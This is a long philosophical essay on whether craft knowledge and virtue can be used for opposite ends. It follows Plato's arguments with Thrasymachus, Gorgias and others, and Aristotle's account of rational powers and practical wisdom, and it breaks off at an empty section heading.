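This answer is consistent, but the example suits Thrasymachus better. Part of a shepherd's job is to judge when the lambs are fat enough to kill. One could say that he judges this as a butcher or a businessman, but other skills can't be divided so neatly. A farmer who force-feeds geese for their livers has to know a good deal about geese, and his skill is in making them ill. Socrates could refuse to call this a craft, but then he would be using his conclusion to choose his examples.

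Socrates argues that crafts differ because each has a different power, and that each gives its own benefit. Medicine gives health and piloting gives safety at sea. If a pilot's health improves because sea air is good for him, nobody calls piloting a kind of medicine. So if a doctor earns a fee while curing people, we shouldn't call medicine a kind of wage-earning either. The fee comes from a separate wage-earning craft, which doctors, builders and pilots all practise alongside their own (346a–e). Rulers need wages too, which can be money, honour or a penalty for refusing to rule. For good men the worst penalty is having to live under someone worse than themselves (347c).

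Critics object that a wage-earning craft benefits the person who practises it, and so contradicts the rule it was meant to protect. Nawar replies that one exception would only narrow the rule, and that the difficulty is a problem for Thrasymachus anyway, because he was the one who said that a craft is responsible only for its proper results. This seems a fair defence of Socrates as a debater, but it doesn't make wage-earning more plausible as a craft, and Socrates never explains what its practitioners have to learn.

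Even so, it makes some sense to separate medicine from wage-earning, because they require different abilities. Shorey remarks in a note that people who do good work aren't always good at getting paid for it. A doctor could learn from a carpenter how to collect his debts. But if Socrates tried to assign poisoning to a separate craft in the same way, that craft would have almost no content of its own, because the poisoner learns from medicine which drugs stop the heart and in what quantity.

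### Outdoing other experts

Thrasymachus now claims that injustice, on a large enough scale, is good judgement, and that just people are simpletons. To refute him, Socrates compares the just and the unjust with experts and the ignorant (349b–350c):

1. The just man doesn't try to outdo another just man, but only the unjust man.
2. The unjust man tries to outdo everyone.
3. A musician tuning a lyre doesn't try to outdo another musician in tightening the strings, but does try to outdo the unmusical. A doctor prescribing food and drink behaves in the same way towards doctors and non-doctors.
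4. In general, a person who knows chooses to do what another person who knows would do, while the ignorant person tries to outdo both the expert and the ignorant.
5. The person who knows is wise, and the wise person is good.
6. So the just man is like the wise and good person, and the unjust man is like the bad and ignorant one.
7. Each of them is such as the person he is like.
8. So the just man is wise and good, and the unjust man is ignorant and bad.

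Socrates reports that Thrasymachus gave way only with a lot of sweating, since it was summer, and that he saw Thrasymachus blush for the first time.

The verb for "outdo", *pleonektein*, means "to have more", and Greeks often used it for greed. The unjust man of step 2 wants more money and power than other people. The unmusical man of step 3 tunes the strings badly, but Baima observes in *Socrates, Thrasymachus, and Competition among the Unjust* that he isn't trying to get more music than anyone else. Shorey liked the conclusion but called the argument a verbal fallacy. Baima tries to rescue the argument by taking the verb to mean going beyond a limit, which a greedy man does with property and a bad musician does with a string. He can cite the *Laws* (906c), where Plato says that the same excess is called disease in a body and injustice in a city.

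Step 7 is also doubtful, because two people can be alike in one way and not in another, as surgeons and burglars are alike in wearing gloves. Baima suggests that Socrates is offering the best explanation of a resemblance, not a strict proof. That helps, but the explanation is only as good as the resemblance. Rachel Barney, whom Baima discusses, doubts that beginners want to outdo experts. Someone learning the piano usually wants to play just as a good pianist does, and fails. Baima answers that Socrates is thinking of people who wrongly believe they are experts, or who only care about looking like experts. Plato's dialogues include many such people, but step 4 is about everyone who lacks knowledge.

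Competitive skills cause more trouble. Barney points out that the poet Hesiod had long before praised the rivalry that makes craftsmen work harder. Nawar thinks Thrasymachus can't object that craftsmen compete, because if true craftsmen never err, none of them can hope to do better than another. This is right for tuning a lyre, since there is a correct pitch and two musicians can both reach it. But it can't be right for boxing, which Socrates had used as an example of skill when he questioned Polemarchus. If two boxers each try to knock the other out first, they can't both succeed, however skilled they are. Thrasymachus would have to deny that boxing is a craft, or else follow *On the Art* and say that a boxer succeeds if he boxes correctly, whoever wins. Applied to rulers, the second answer would mean that a tyrant could rule without error on the day a rival threw him out of the city, and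 Thrasymachus doesn't admire tyrants for that kind of success.

Experts in a competitive skill may still agree about how to practise it. Two chess masters who look at the same position may pick the same move, although each wants to beat the other. C. D. C. Reeve objected that unjust men could likewise agree about how to be unjust, while each tries to get the better of the rest. Baima replies that unjust men always disagree in practice, because each thinks the goods should go to him. Boxers, by contrast, accept common rules and need good opponents to improve. This account fits sport reasonably well, but it doesn't fit generals, who may accept hardly any common rules and would prefer an incompetent enemy. Yet Socrates had counted stealing the enemy's plans among the skills of a good guardian of an army.

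The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* also finds the use of *pleonektein* confusing, but draws a better point from the argument. Thrasymachus assumes that one person can gain only if another loses. That is true of a stolen deposit but not of the goods many crafts produce, since a doctor who cures one patient makes nobody else less healthy.

Step 4 does not rule out the deliberate errors of the *Hippias Minor*. An expert who gives a wrong total on purpose is not saying what experts who answer truthfully would say, but Socrates asks what another expert would do "in the same action". Agreement among experts shows that they know something, but not that they use it for anyone's good. Two doctors who both want to kill a man quietly, for example, may agree on the drug and the dose, while an amateur poisoner would probably use too much.

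### Whether the two pictures conflict

Socrates tells Polemarchus that medicine equips a man to cause disease, and later tells Thrasymachus that it aims only at the patient's good. The two claims are compatible if a doctor can use his knowledge without practising medicine, like the music teacher who spoils a pupil's ear on purpose. Socrates' wording favours this reading. He says only that no doctor seeks his own advantage "in so far as he is a physician" (342d), and he recognises that the same man also earns fees. If a doctor can act as something other than a doctor when he earns fees, he can also do so when he uses his knowledge to poison someone.

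Nawar mentions another possibility, that a craft may achieve its good by harming as well as by healing. A surgeon who amputates a gangrenous foot does something like this. But this covers only harm that benefits the patient, and the doctor may not be the person to judge when it does. In the *Laches*, a dialogue about courage, the general Nicias says that doctors know what is healthy and what is diseased, but not whether a particular patient would be better off recovering. On his view, medicine aims at health, but someone else has to know whether health would be good for the patient.

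The distinction between the doctor and the man who is a doctor is of little use against Thrasymachus. A king might govern for his subjects' benefit every morning and rob them every afternoon. Socrates can say that the king is a ruler only in the mornings, but Thrasymachus could agree and reply that the king gains more from the afternoons. To show that the king has a reason to stop robbing his subjects, Socrates has to say something about what is good for the king, as he does at the end of Book I when he argues that only a just soul lives well.

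### The dispute over Plato's view of craft

Besides the argument with Thrasymachus, the *Gorgias* gives evidence that Plato thought crafts aim at something good. In it, Socrates refuses to call rhetoric or cookery a craft. He contrasts cookery, which aims at what is pleasant, with medicine, which aims at what is best for the body. According to Nawar, some commentators, such as Paul Woodruff, make aiming at something good central to Plato's idea of craft. They could hold that a craft aims at some good, such as the useful cloaks that weaving produces, without accepting Socrates' claim to Thrasymachus that a craft benefits its own object.

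Hulme Kozey argued against this view in 2019. She accepts that many crafts are beneficial, and that the political craft is good without qualification, but she denies that a practice must aim at the good to be a craft. Plato treats neutral practices such as drama as crafts, and in the *Sophist* he includes piracy. In her view, rhetoric fails to be a craft in the *Gorgias* only because it lacks a rational account of what it does. She finds the same test in the *Phaedrus*, where Socrates makes rhetoric's status as a craft depend on reason, not on good aims.

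The wording of the *Gorgias* supports her well. At 465a Socrates calls cookery shameful because it aims at the pleasant without regard for the best, and gives a separate reason for denying that it is a craft, which is that it can't explain the nature of what it provides. The *Sophist* is less decisive, since its main speaker is a visitor from Elea, not Socrates, and he may be classifying pirates for his own purposes. Still, his list of ways to hunt by force includes tyranny, which Socrates tells Thrasymachus cannot be a craft of ruling. Nawar himself thinks the evidence is unclear, because Socrates often argues from what the other speaker believes. On this more cautious view, neither the thief passage nor the reply to Thrasymachus shows what Plato thought a craft was.

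If crafts must aim at the good, Polemarchus can answer the argument about the thief. Guarding money would be a craft and stealing it would not, so the just man, as a just man, would never be a thief, however well he knew how to steal. This might not reassure a depositor, since his banker could still run off with the money and would only stop being a guardian when he did.

If Hulme Kozey is right, the idea of craft doesn't give Polemarchus even this answer. Theft could be a craft with methods as respectable as piracy's, and nothing in the skill of guarding would favour the owner over the thief. Polemarchus could still say that justice is one of the exceptional crafts, good without qualification like the political craft. He would then have to explain what knowledge keeps a just man from stealing, and comparisons with doctors, boxers and commanders wouldn't help.

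## Why one kind of knowledge covers both opposites

In both dialogues Socrates uses examples to show that an expert can produce either of two opposite results, but he never explains why. Plato gives part of an explanation in the *Phaedo*, where Socrates says that someone who knows what is best would also know what is worse, "since the science of both is the same" (97d). Socrates is recalling his response to the philosopher Anaxagoras, who held that mind arranges everything. Socrates took this to mean that each thing is as it is because that is best for it, so that to learn whether the earth is flat or round, he would only need to find out which shape is best.

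Socrates says in passing that one kind of knowledge covers both opposites, but he doesn't argue for it. He is also talking about understanding the world, not changing it. Someone who knows which shape would be worse for the earth still can't reshape it. Aristotle tries to explain both why knowledge of one opposite brings knowledge of the other and how a person gets from knowing to doing.

### Heat and medicine

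In *Metaphysics* Θ.2, Aristotle describes a power as a source of change in another thing, or in the same thing considered as other. The second phrase covers a doctor who treats himself, because he acts on himself as a patient. Some powers belong to lifeless things and others to the rational part of the soul, where Aristotle puts all the crafts. A hot thing can only heat, he says, but medicine can produce disease as well as health. His explanation runs roughly as follows:

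1. Medicine is knowledge, and knowledge consists in an account (*logos*) of its subject, in this case an account of what health is.
2. The same account makes clear both a thing and its absence, or privation.
3. Disease is the absence of health.
4. So someone who has the account of health also understands disease.
5. The soul has a source of movement, so a person can act on what he understands.
6. So a doctor can start from a single account and produce either health or disease.

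Campbell (2026), in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*, illustrates the second and third steps with an ancient definition of health as the right balance of hot and wet elements in a living thing. Disease is then the lack of that balance in a living thing. The definition of disease has to specify a living thing because a stone also lacks the balance but isn't ill.

Fire heats other things by being hot, and it can't also cool them because it can't be hot and cold at once. A doctor works from an account rather than by passing on her own health, and one account can cover both health and disease without being healthy or diseased itself.

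The doctor also needs a method. Grgić (2020), in *Aristotle's Rational Powers and the Explanation of Action*, cites another passage of the *Metaphysics* (Z.7), where the doctor reasons backwards from the result. For the patient to be healthy, his body must be in an even state, and for that it must be warm, and so on until the doctor reaches something she can do herself. She then treats the patient by following the same steps in the opposite order.

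Negating these steps wouldn't make anyone a skilled poisoner. Someone who knows that warmth cures a chill can infer that a patient left in the cold will probably stay ill, but not how to give a healthy man jaundice. According to the *Introduction* (2026) to a special issue of the journal *Philosophy*, Kim Frost argues that Aristotle has more in mind than a bare definition, and that the doctor's account must connect health with many other things, such as body temperature. That makes the explanation more plausible, but the doctor's power to harm then comes largely from her knowledge of causes, and much less from the fact that disease is the absence of health.

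### Why health comes first

Aristotle adds that the account is of health in itself, and of disease only "by denial and removal". As Campbell explains, we have to mention health to say what disease is, but we can say what health is without mentioning disease. Health is a single condition, whereas a body can fall short of it in countless ways that have nothing else in common. People would have to understand disease through health whatever their reason for studying medicine, even if they all wanted to poison someone.

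Arithmetic shows this asymmetry clearly. Three times seven hundred has one right answer, and the wrong answers have in common only that they aren't 2,100. Modern medicine shows it less clearly, because a doctor can define tuberculosis by the bacterium that causes it and needs to mention health only to explain why the infection counts as a disease. The asymmetry is therefore more convincing for disease in general than for particular diseases, and a person can make someone ill only by causing a particular disease.

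Grgić concludes that crafts are not "genuinely two-sided". A single power to raise and lower one's arm would be genuinely two-sided, because neither ability would depend on the other. A doctor, however, can produce disease only because she can produce health. This seems right about a doctor who works from her account of health. But a gardener who knows that a certain berry is deadly can kill someone with it, though he has never cured anybody. Aristotle could answer that the gardener has no craft. That would save the claim about medicine, but it would also mean that someone can have the power to poison without the craft of medicine.

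Aristotle also says that the account applies to disease "in a sense, accidentally". Campbell takes "accidentally" to mean "indirectly", by way of negation. Aristotle can't mean that a doctor who poisons someone with a carefully measured dose does it by luck. Frost thinks Aristotle's theory is the best one in Western philosophy because it explains why neither result is an accident.

### The Hippocratic Oath

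Socrates told Thrasymachus that medicine aims at the patient's good, but he gave little reason for this. Baker (2020), in *Aristotle on the Nature and Politics of Medicine*, finds a reason in the priority of health. Medicine consists in an account of health, so health is its natural aim, whatever the practitioner wants. In the *Eudemian Ethics* (II.10), Aristotle says that the same knowledge produces health in accordance with its nature and disease contrary to its nature. He adds that a person can use knowledge to produce something other than its proper object, whereas nobody can use sight to see what isn't visible.

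Baker distinguishes three uses of medicine. A doctor can use it to heal, which is its proper use. She can use it to produce something that is neither health nor disease, such as warmth or a change in someone's looks, which is incidental to medicine but not contrary to it. Or she can use it to make someone ill, which is contrary to its nature even if he asks her to or would be better off ill. Like Nicias in the *Laches*, Aristotle doesn't count knowing what is best for the patient overall as part of medicine. He says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that pleurisy is a worse complaint than a tendency to stumble, but that a man who stumbles may be captured or killed by his enemies.

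Aristotle also complains in the *Politics* that some people turn every craft into a way of making money. Baker suggests that a doctor who does this might drag out a cure, or obey a paying patient who wants something harmful. Baker infers from Aristotle's theory that a wise politician would therefore see the need for something like the Hippocratic Oath, in which ancient doctors swore to give no deadly drug, "even when asked to do so". Aristotle himself never mentions the Oath.

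Defining disease in terms of health doesn't by itself make health the aim of medicine. We can't define a forged banknote without mentioning genuine ones, but a forger's expertise aims at forgeries. Aristotle also needs the claim, which he makes in the same chapter of the *Eudemian Ethics*, that an end is by nature always a good. Even then, as Baker accepts, a doctor can know medicine without wanting to heal anybody. Doctors have to swear an oath because medical knowledge alone isn't enough to stop them from poisoning people.

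### What decides between the opposites

In *Metaphysics* Θ.5, Aristotle argues that something besides knowledge must determine which result the doctor produces. When a hot thing meets something it can heat, it must heat it. If medicine worked this way, a doctor who met a patient would have to make him healthy and ill at the same time, which is impossible. Aristotle identifies the deciding factor as "desire or will", in W. D. Ross's translation. Other translators use "choice" instead of "will", since the Greek word, *prohairesis*, means a desire that a person forms by deliberating.

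The natural aim of medicine that Baker describes is not a motive, so it doesn't lead a doctor to heal by default. Campbell quotes a passage from *On the Soul* in which Aristotle observes that people who know medicine don't always heal, because something other than knowledge is in control. A doctor needs a desire in order to heal, just as she needs one in order to harm.

Aristotle adds that when a person decisively desires one of the two results, and the conditions are right, she must produce it. He sees no need to say "if nothing external prevents it", because a power is always a power to act in suitable conditions. When Socrates defined power to Hippias, he made a similar allowance for illness but did not explain the wish to act. Aristotle treats desire as a separate cause.

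Plato comes near to this point in the *Phaedo*, where Socrates jokes that his bones and sinews would long ago have been in Megara or Boeotia if he had thought it best to escape from prison. His body was capable of leaving or staying, and his opinion of what was best decided which he did. Aristotle says that desire decides, rather than opinion, and he counts appetite as a kind of desire. His account therefore allows for a doctor who thinks she ought to heal her patient but wants his money more.

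Scholars disagree about when a doctor exercises her medical knowledge. Most treat medicine as a single power that she exercises both when she heals and when she harms. Campbell thinks that she exercises it only in considering what health or disease is, and that a desire must join with this knowledge before she affects the patient. He points out that Aristotle applies the principle that one science covers both opposites even to metaphysics, which doesn't produce anything. But Aristotle also calls every craft a source of change and says, in Ross's translation, that rational powers "produce contrary effects", which seems to count against Campbell's reading. Campbell replies that the account of health is a source of change because the doctor's deliberation starts from it. On either reading, medical knowledge alone doesn't make a doctor act.

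### Two doses of one drug

Suppose a doctor knows that two grams of a drug will cure a patient's fever, six will make him very sick, and twenty will kill him. She had to learn about the larger doses to prescribe the drug safely. This is a simpler reason than Aristotle's for expecting a good doctor to know how to kill. It also explains how she knows the lethal dose, which nobody could work out by negating a definition of health.

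The doctor knows what each dose will do, but this knowledge doesn't determine which one she will give. If she learns that food slows the drug, she can use this to make either the cure or the murder more reliable. Another doctor who knows as much medicine may give two grams where she gives twenty. They may want different things or disagree about something outside medicine, such as whether the patient's will leaves them money.

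The drug itself can also both cure and kill, but it has only one effect at a given dose in a given body, so it isn't a capacity for opposites in Aristotle's sense. Once the patient has swallowed twenty grams, the doctor's wishes make no difference unless she has an antidote.

Grgić argues that medicine is two-sided only when we consider it in general. If a doctor decisively wants to cure a particular patient and has the drug to hand, her power on that occasion is a power to cure him. Grgić also recalls Aristotle's remark that doctors don't deliberate about whether to heal. A doctor who is choosing between a curative dose of two grams and a lethal dose of twenty must therefore be deliberating in some other capacity, perhaps as someone who stands to inherit from the patient. This resembles what Socrates says to Thrasymachus about the doctor in the strict sense.

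### Healing, harming and doing nothing

The doctor could also withhold the drug. Healing and harming are contraries, so she can't do both to the same patient at once, but she can do neither. Healing and not healing are contradictories, so she has to do one or the other. Doing nothing can still harm him. If she knows that the fever will kill him without treatment, she can bring about his death by withholding it.

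Philosophers now use the term "two-way power" for a single power to do something or its opposite, but they disagree about what counts as the opposite. In *Agency as a Two-Way Power* (2020), Helen Steward defends the idea of a power to act or refrain, such as the power to raise one's arm or not. Frost had objected that no such power could exist. If one description fits both acting and refraining, the power is a one-way power to do whatever the description says. If no single description fits both, we seem to have two powers instead of one. A power to heal or harm is easier to defend, because the doctor uses the same account of health for both.

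Steward finds the power to act or refrain in Θ.5 as well. In Ross's translation, Aristotle mentions what "the animal desires decisively", and animals have desires but no crafts. Campbell replies that the Greek sentence has no word for "animal" and that Aristotle is still discussing people with rational powers. Maria Alvarez relies instead on *Nicomachean Ethics* III.5, where Ross translates Aristotle as saying that whenever acting is "in our power", not acting is too. Campbell points out that the Greek phrase means "up to us" and doesn't contain Aristotle's word for power. Aristotle is saying that we, not nature or chance, are the cause of what we do and don't do. Campbell's reading of both passages is stronger, and Frost agrees that Aristotle's two-way powers have little to do with freedom. People can obviously refrain from acting, whether or not Aristotle thought they needed a special power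 for it.

The *Introduction* calls Plato the first Western philosopher to discuss two-way powers, and its example is the arithmetician of the *Hippias Minor*. She can give a true total or a false one, and these are contraries because she can also give neither by saying nothing. The doctors in both dialogues have a power for contraries too, since they can cause illness as well as cure it.

To run slowly, the runner only has to hold back some of his strength, as the wrestler does when he falls on purpose. He doesn't need an account of speed. These cases are closer to refraining, and Aristotle's explanation doesn't apply to them, since a child who has never thought about running can run more slowly than her best. Socrates' definition of power also fits the ability to act or refrain, such as Hippias' ability to write Socrates' name or leave the page blank.

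Guarding and stealing are harder to classify. The absence of guarding is neglect, and money can lie neglected for years without anyone stealing it. Grgić similarly denies that demolishing a house is the relevant opposite of building one, and he doubts that anyone needed a builder's knowledge to knock down a small Greek house of clay bricks. Aristotle's explanation therefore supports Socrates' claim about the doctor much better than his claim that the guard can also steal.

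In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, as Campbell sets out the argument, Aristotle assumes that if doing something in certain circumstances is virtuous, then not doing it is vicious. Much injustice consists in not doing what one should, such as failing to return a deposit, pay a debt or turn up as a witness. Nobody needs a craft to refrain from acting, so an expert in justice would be no better at this kind of injustice than anyone else, even if justice were a capacity for opposites, which Aristotle denies.

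## Whether virtue can be misused

The puzzle about justice comes from three claims that are hard to give up:

1. Virtue is knowledge.
2. Whoever has knowledge of a subject can use it to produce either of two opposite results.
3. Nobody can use virtue to do wrong.

Three claims cannot all be true: justice is knowledge, people can use all knowledge in opposite ways, and a just person cannot use justice to cheat. If the first two are true, a just woman can use her justice to cheat, and a reader who accepts the conclusion of the *Hippias Minor* as it stands has to say that she can. In other dialogues, Plato avoids this result by exempting one kind of knowledge from the second claim. Aristotle denies that virtue is the kind of knowledge that people can use in opposite ways.

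One could also weaken the last claim and say that the just woman *could* use her justice to cheat but never does. The three claims are then consistent, but they don't explain why she never cheats.

### The boxer and the pupil of justice

Plato's *Gorgias* contains both an ordinary skill that people can misuse and an apparent exception. Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, boasts that he has often persuaded patients to accept medicine or surgery when his brother, a doctor, could not. He admits that a speaker could abuse this power, and compares rhetoric with boxing (456c–457c). A man who has trained at a wrestling school might hit his parents. Gorgias thinks only the boxer deserves blame, and that the city shouldn't hate or expel the trainer, who taught him to fight enemies and wrongdoers in self-defence.

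Socrates then asks whether a student of rhetoric needs to know what is just. Gorgias supposes that a pupil who doesn't know will learn it from him, and Socrates argues as follows (460a–c):

1. A man who has learnt building is a builder, and one who has learnt medicine is a doctor.
2. So a man who has learnt what is just is just.
3. The just man does what is just, and wishes to do it.
4. So the just man never wishes to act unjustly.
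5. Gorgias' pupils have all learnt what is just.
6. So none of them ever wishes to do wrong.

Socrates concludes that anyone who has learned what is just wishes to act justly. Gorgias can't accept this and also warn that his pupils may misuse rhetoric. But the comparison with building and medicine doesn't support the conclusion. Someone who learns medicine becomes a doctor in the sense that he can treat patients, and he may still poison people. By the same reasoning, someone who learns what is just should become an expert on justice, perhaps an excellent legal adviser, who may still cheat his clients. Socrates then uses "just" in its usual sense, to describe a person who wishes to act justly. He gives no reason for moving from one meaning to the other, and Gorgias answers only "Apparently." Gorgias's pupil Polus protests that Gorgias was ashamed to deny that he could teach justice. Socrates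 says they would need a long discussion to settle the matter.

Even so, Socrates holds on to the idea. Later in the dialogue he mocks teachers who claim to make people good and then complain that their pupils have cheated them. A boxing trainer whose pupil attacks him can reasonably say that he taught the man to box, but a teacher of justice whose pupil runs off without paying can hardly say that he taught the man to be just. Justice and boxing do differ in this way, but the difference doesn't show that justice is knowledge, since the pupil may have learnt everything about paying debts and lacked something else needed to be just.

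### Knowledge of good and bad

In the *Euthydemus* (280b–281e), Socrates argues that only wisdom is good in itself. He says people must use good things as well as own them, and must use them rightly, since using a thing wrongly does more harm than leaving it alone. Knowledge of carpentry guides the right use of wood, and some knowledge must likewise guide the right use of wealth, health and beauty. A man with no sense is better off poor, weak and obscure, because he will do less and so make fewer mistakes. Socrates concludes that the things people call good are "greater evils than their opposites" when ignorance guides them.

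Socrates lists courage and self-control among the things that a senseless man is better off without. So he thinks that people can misuse at least some of what they ordinarily call virtue, as a brave but stupid officer does when he leads his men into a trap. Wisdom is the exception because it makes the use of everything else right. If a man could use wisdom wrongly, he would need something further to guide him in using it, and that would more properly be called wisdom.

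The *Charmides* has a similar exception (174b–d). Socrates imagines a city in which experts do all the work, and asks which kind of knowledge would make its people happy. His interlocutor Critias eventually answers that it is the knowledge of good and bad. Socrates adds that without this knowledge medicine will still make people healthy, shoemakers will still provide shoes and pilots will still prevent deaths at sea, but none of this will be done well or to anyone's benefit.

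The knowledge of good and bad covers two opposites, so it isn't obvious why nobody could misuse it. Suppose a guardian wants to ruin the boy in his care. If he doesn't know what is really bad for people, he may steal the boy's fortune and accidentally make him a better man. Knowledge of good and bad would prevent this mistake. We could define "wisdom" as whatever guarantees right use, which would rule out misusing it, but it would remain unclear whether any knowledge meets that definition.

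Socrates looks for such knowledge later in the *Euthydemus* (289–291), one that both produces something and includes knowing how to use it. Lyre-makers can't play what they make. Plato writes that generals capture a city and hand it over to politicians, as quail-hunters hand their birds to quail-keepers. The search ends at the kingly craft, where Socrates and his companions find themselves back where they began, as if in a labyrinth.

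Tankha (1990), in *The Analogy Between Virtue and Crafts in Plato's Early Dialogues*, identifies the special knowledge as self-knowledge. Every craft has its own subject, and virtue's subject is the self or soul. Tankha argues that this explains why nobody can misuse virtue. The proposal at least deals with the case of the guardian, whose knowledge was about somebody else. But a gambler may know exactly which moods make him gamble and put himself in one because he wants to play. Whether he uses his self-knowledge to stop or carry on seems to depend on what he wants.

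### Why Plato needs a claim about desire

When Polus says that orators and tyrants have great power because they kill and banish anyone they want, Socrates replies that they do what they see fit but not what they want (*Gorgias* 466–468). *Desire and Great Power in the Gorgias* explains the reasoning. People who take bitter medicine want only the health they think it will bring. Similarly, a tyrant banishes a rival because he thinks this will be good for him. If it turns out to be bad for him, he has done something he never wanted. Socrates also gets Polus to admit that doing what one sees fit without intelligence is an evil.

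Socrates could have used this claim to give Gorgias much the same argument that Jones and Sharma supply for the *Hippias Minor*: someone who has learnt what is just knows that injustice would harm him, and so never wishes to commit it. The argument assumes that everyone wants what is good for himself, and that pleasure, anger and fear never overpower a person's knowledge of what is good for him.

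The assumption about desire applies to everyone. The tyrant and the just man both want what is good for them, and they differ only in what they know. Plato can therefore rely on a desire and still maintain that virtue is knowledge, without needing the just man to have any special wish to be fair.

Each of the argument's premises is open to doubt. People sometimes seem to ruin themselves knowingly, for instance to spite a former husband, and it is not obvious that injustice always harms the unjust person. *Desire and Great Power in the Gorgias* describes someone who commits the perfect crime. Like a doctor who uses her expertise to kill, he has put his reason to a bad use, but he is now "filthy rich" and may think the money is worth a damaged soul. Socrates compares injustice in the soul to disease in the body, but he gets Polus to agree that injustice is worse chiefly because Polus finds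 it more shameful, and an opponent who was less well brought up might not find it so.

In the *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that it makes no sense to say that pleasure overcomes knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars dispute whether he accepts this conclusion himself. He may only be showing Protagoras what follows from Protagoras's own view that virtue is teachable.

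Later in the *Republic* the exception depends more openly on desire. Hannan finds two reasons why a philosopher who knows the Forms will not do wrong. Philosophers naturally love the truth, which most people don't, and contact with the Forms changes the soul, so that a just and temperate character follows (490a–c). In Book VII (518d–519a) Socrates says that the power of thought never disappears, but becomes useful or harmful depending on which way the soul is turned. He mentions clever rogues whose small souls see sharply, and who do more evil the more sharply they see. The philosopher doesn't become one of them because his education redirects his desires as well as his intellect. By this point Plato can say that virtue is knowledge only because nobody acquires the knowledge without also acquiring the right desires.

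### Squinting and misspelling

Aristotle discusses the problem in a short chapter near the end of his *Eudemian Ethics* (VIII.1). The manuscripts are so corrupt that editors have to repair the Greek before anyone can follow the argument. Hannan offers a reconstruction, with several emendations of her own, in which Aristotle asks whether practical wisdom is a capacity for opposites.

In H. Rackham's translation of Aristotle's *Eudemian Ethics*, the chapter begins with the example of an eye. A person can use it to see properly, or he can squint so that one object looks like two. Both are uses of the eye as an eye, whereas selling it or eating it would not be. Similarly, someone who knows how to spell can write a word correctly or misspell it on purpose. In the 2012 translation by Brad Inwood and Raphael Woolf, Aristotle remarks that if each thing had only one use as what it is, people who acted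 foolishly from wisdom would also be acting wisely. But the eye and the knowledge of spelling each have two such uses.

If the virtues are knowledge, then, a man could do unjust acts from justice, as he misspells from his knowledge of spelling. Michael Woods, in his commentary, thinks Aristotle considers this absurd enough to settle the question. Hannan disagrees, since Aristotle says only that *if* this is impossible, the virtues aren't knowledge, and the *Hippias Minor* had made it hard to take the impossibility for granted. On her reading, the main argument is about practical wisdom:

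1. When a person misuses any other kind of knowledge, something else controls it and turns it to the wrong use.
2. So if practical wisdom were knowledge, something could turn it to the wrong use.
3. No other knowledge could do so, because practical wisdom is in charge of the rest. Nor could virtue of character, because practical wisdom makes use of it.
4. The remaining candidate is a strong appetite, as in a person who lacks self-control.
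5. But if a bad appetite could turn wisdom into folly, a good appetite could turn folly into wisdom, and people could act wisely from ignorance.
6. This is absurd. Intemperance can make a doctor misuse medicine, but temperance can't make an ignorant man heal anyone.
7. So nothing can turn practical wisdom to the wrong use, and it is not knowledge.

Aristotle concludes that Socrates was right to say that nothing is mightier than wisdom, but wrong to call wisdom knowledge. For Aristotle, wisdom is "another kind of cognition", and people who have it also have good desires.

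The fifth step is the weakest. Appetite might be able to ruin wisdom without being able to create it, just as a hammer can smash a watch but can't mend it. Aristotle's own example in step 6 has this pattern, since intemperance spoils the use of medicine but temperance can't supply medical knowledge. If practical wisdom followed the same pattern, it would be like medicine after all. As Hannan explains Aristotle's point, ignorance of medicine is only an absence, which gives a good desire nothing to work on, whereas vice is more than the absence of an ability. Aristotle could reply that folly is also a positive condition, which a good desire could reverse. But he doesn't explain why a good desire should turn a fool's judgement more easily than an ignorant man's.

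Some modern philosophers don't find it absurd that people can act well despite bad judgement. Hannan mentions Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's discussion of Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in a runaway slave, can't bring himself to do it, and despises himself for his weakness. Huck's feelings are better than his principles, but they never correct his reasoning, and he continues to think he has done wrong. His case therefore isn't quite the one Aristotle rejects.

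Uncertainty about the text also affects the argument. The manuscripts have a meaningless fragment at the point where appetite is supposed to turn practical wisdom round. Hannan fills the gap with words meaning "the practical wisdom of the person who lacks self-control", and admits that this is far from obviously correct. A few lines later, Aristotle says in Rackham's version that the just man can do everything the unjust man can. Hannan, who leaves out a word that editors have added, has him say the reverse, that the unjust man can do everything the just man can. Her version would fit her view that virtue, unlike medicine, doesn't enable anyone to do new things, since a thief can return a deposit as easily as anyone else. But the next words, that inability is contained in ability, make better sense after Rackham's version.

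### States that work in one direction

Aristotle draws the contrast more simply in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (V.1, 1129a11–17). The same capacity or science covers contraries, but a state of character doesn't produce the contrary of its usual results. His example is health, which leads us to do only what is healthy, and a man walks healthily when he walks as a healthy man would. He defines justice as the state that inclines people towards just actions, leads them to act justly, and makes them wish for just results.

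Aristotle's comparison with health proves less than he needs. A healthy man can limp to amuse his children and still be healthy. A just man's wish for just results keeps him from robbing his neighbour for amusement, and health has no counterpart to that wish. Aristotle doesn't mean that a single lapse makes a man unjust. Later in the same book he says that a man may steal without being a thief, whereas Socrates had called Polemarchus' just man a thief before he stole anything.

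Aristotle gives his shortest answer to the *Hippias Minor* in *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.5 (1140b21–24), where he says that the person who errs willingly is preferable in a craft but worse in practical wisdom and the virtues. He accepts what Socrates says about the runner, the archer and the doctor, and objects at the same point as Hippias. Hannan thinks the remark briefly echoes the chapter on the eye and dates from a later period, when Aristotle had by then reserved the word *epistēmē* for knowledge of things that cannot be otherwise. Aristotle now contrasts practical wisdom with craft, where he had earlier contrasted it with knowledge.

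The same chapter also gives a reason to think practical wisdom is different. Pleasure and pain destroy a person's judgements about what to do, but not his judgement that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles. A man corrupted by pleasure no longer sees what he should aim at. An accountant who becomes greedy can therefore remain good at arithmetic, but he loses his practical wisdom and so can't use it for bad ends.

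Aristotle says in VI.9 that a bad man, if he is clever, may still calculate correctly how to get what he has set his mind on, and so get himself a great evil. He later calls this ability cleverness, and says that nobody can have practical wisdom without being good. One could suspect that practical wisdom is just a more respectable name for cleverness in a good person. Aristotle has to reply that vice distorts people's view of what is worth doing. It often does, as when an embezzler persuades himself that he is only borrowing. Other embezzlers seem to know perfectly well that they are stealing and that stealing is wrong. Aristotle would have to say that they don't fully grasp this, and Socrates would have said much the same.

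### Grammar and the blackboard

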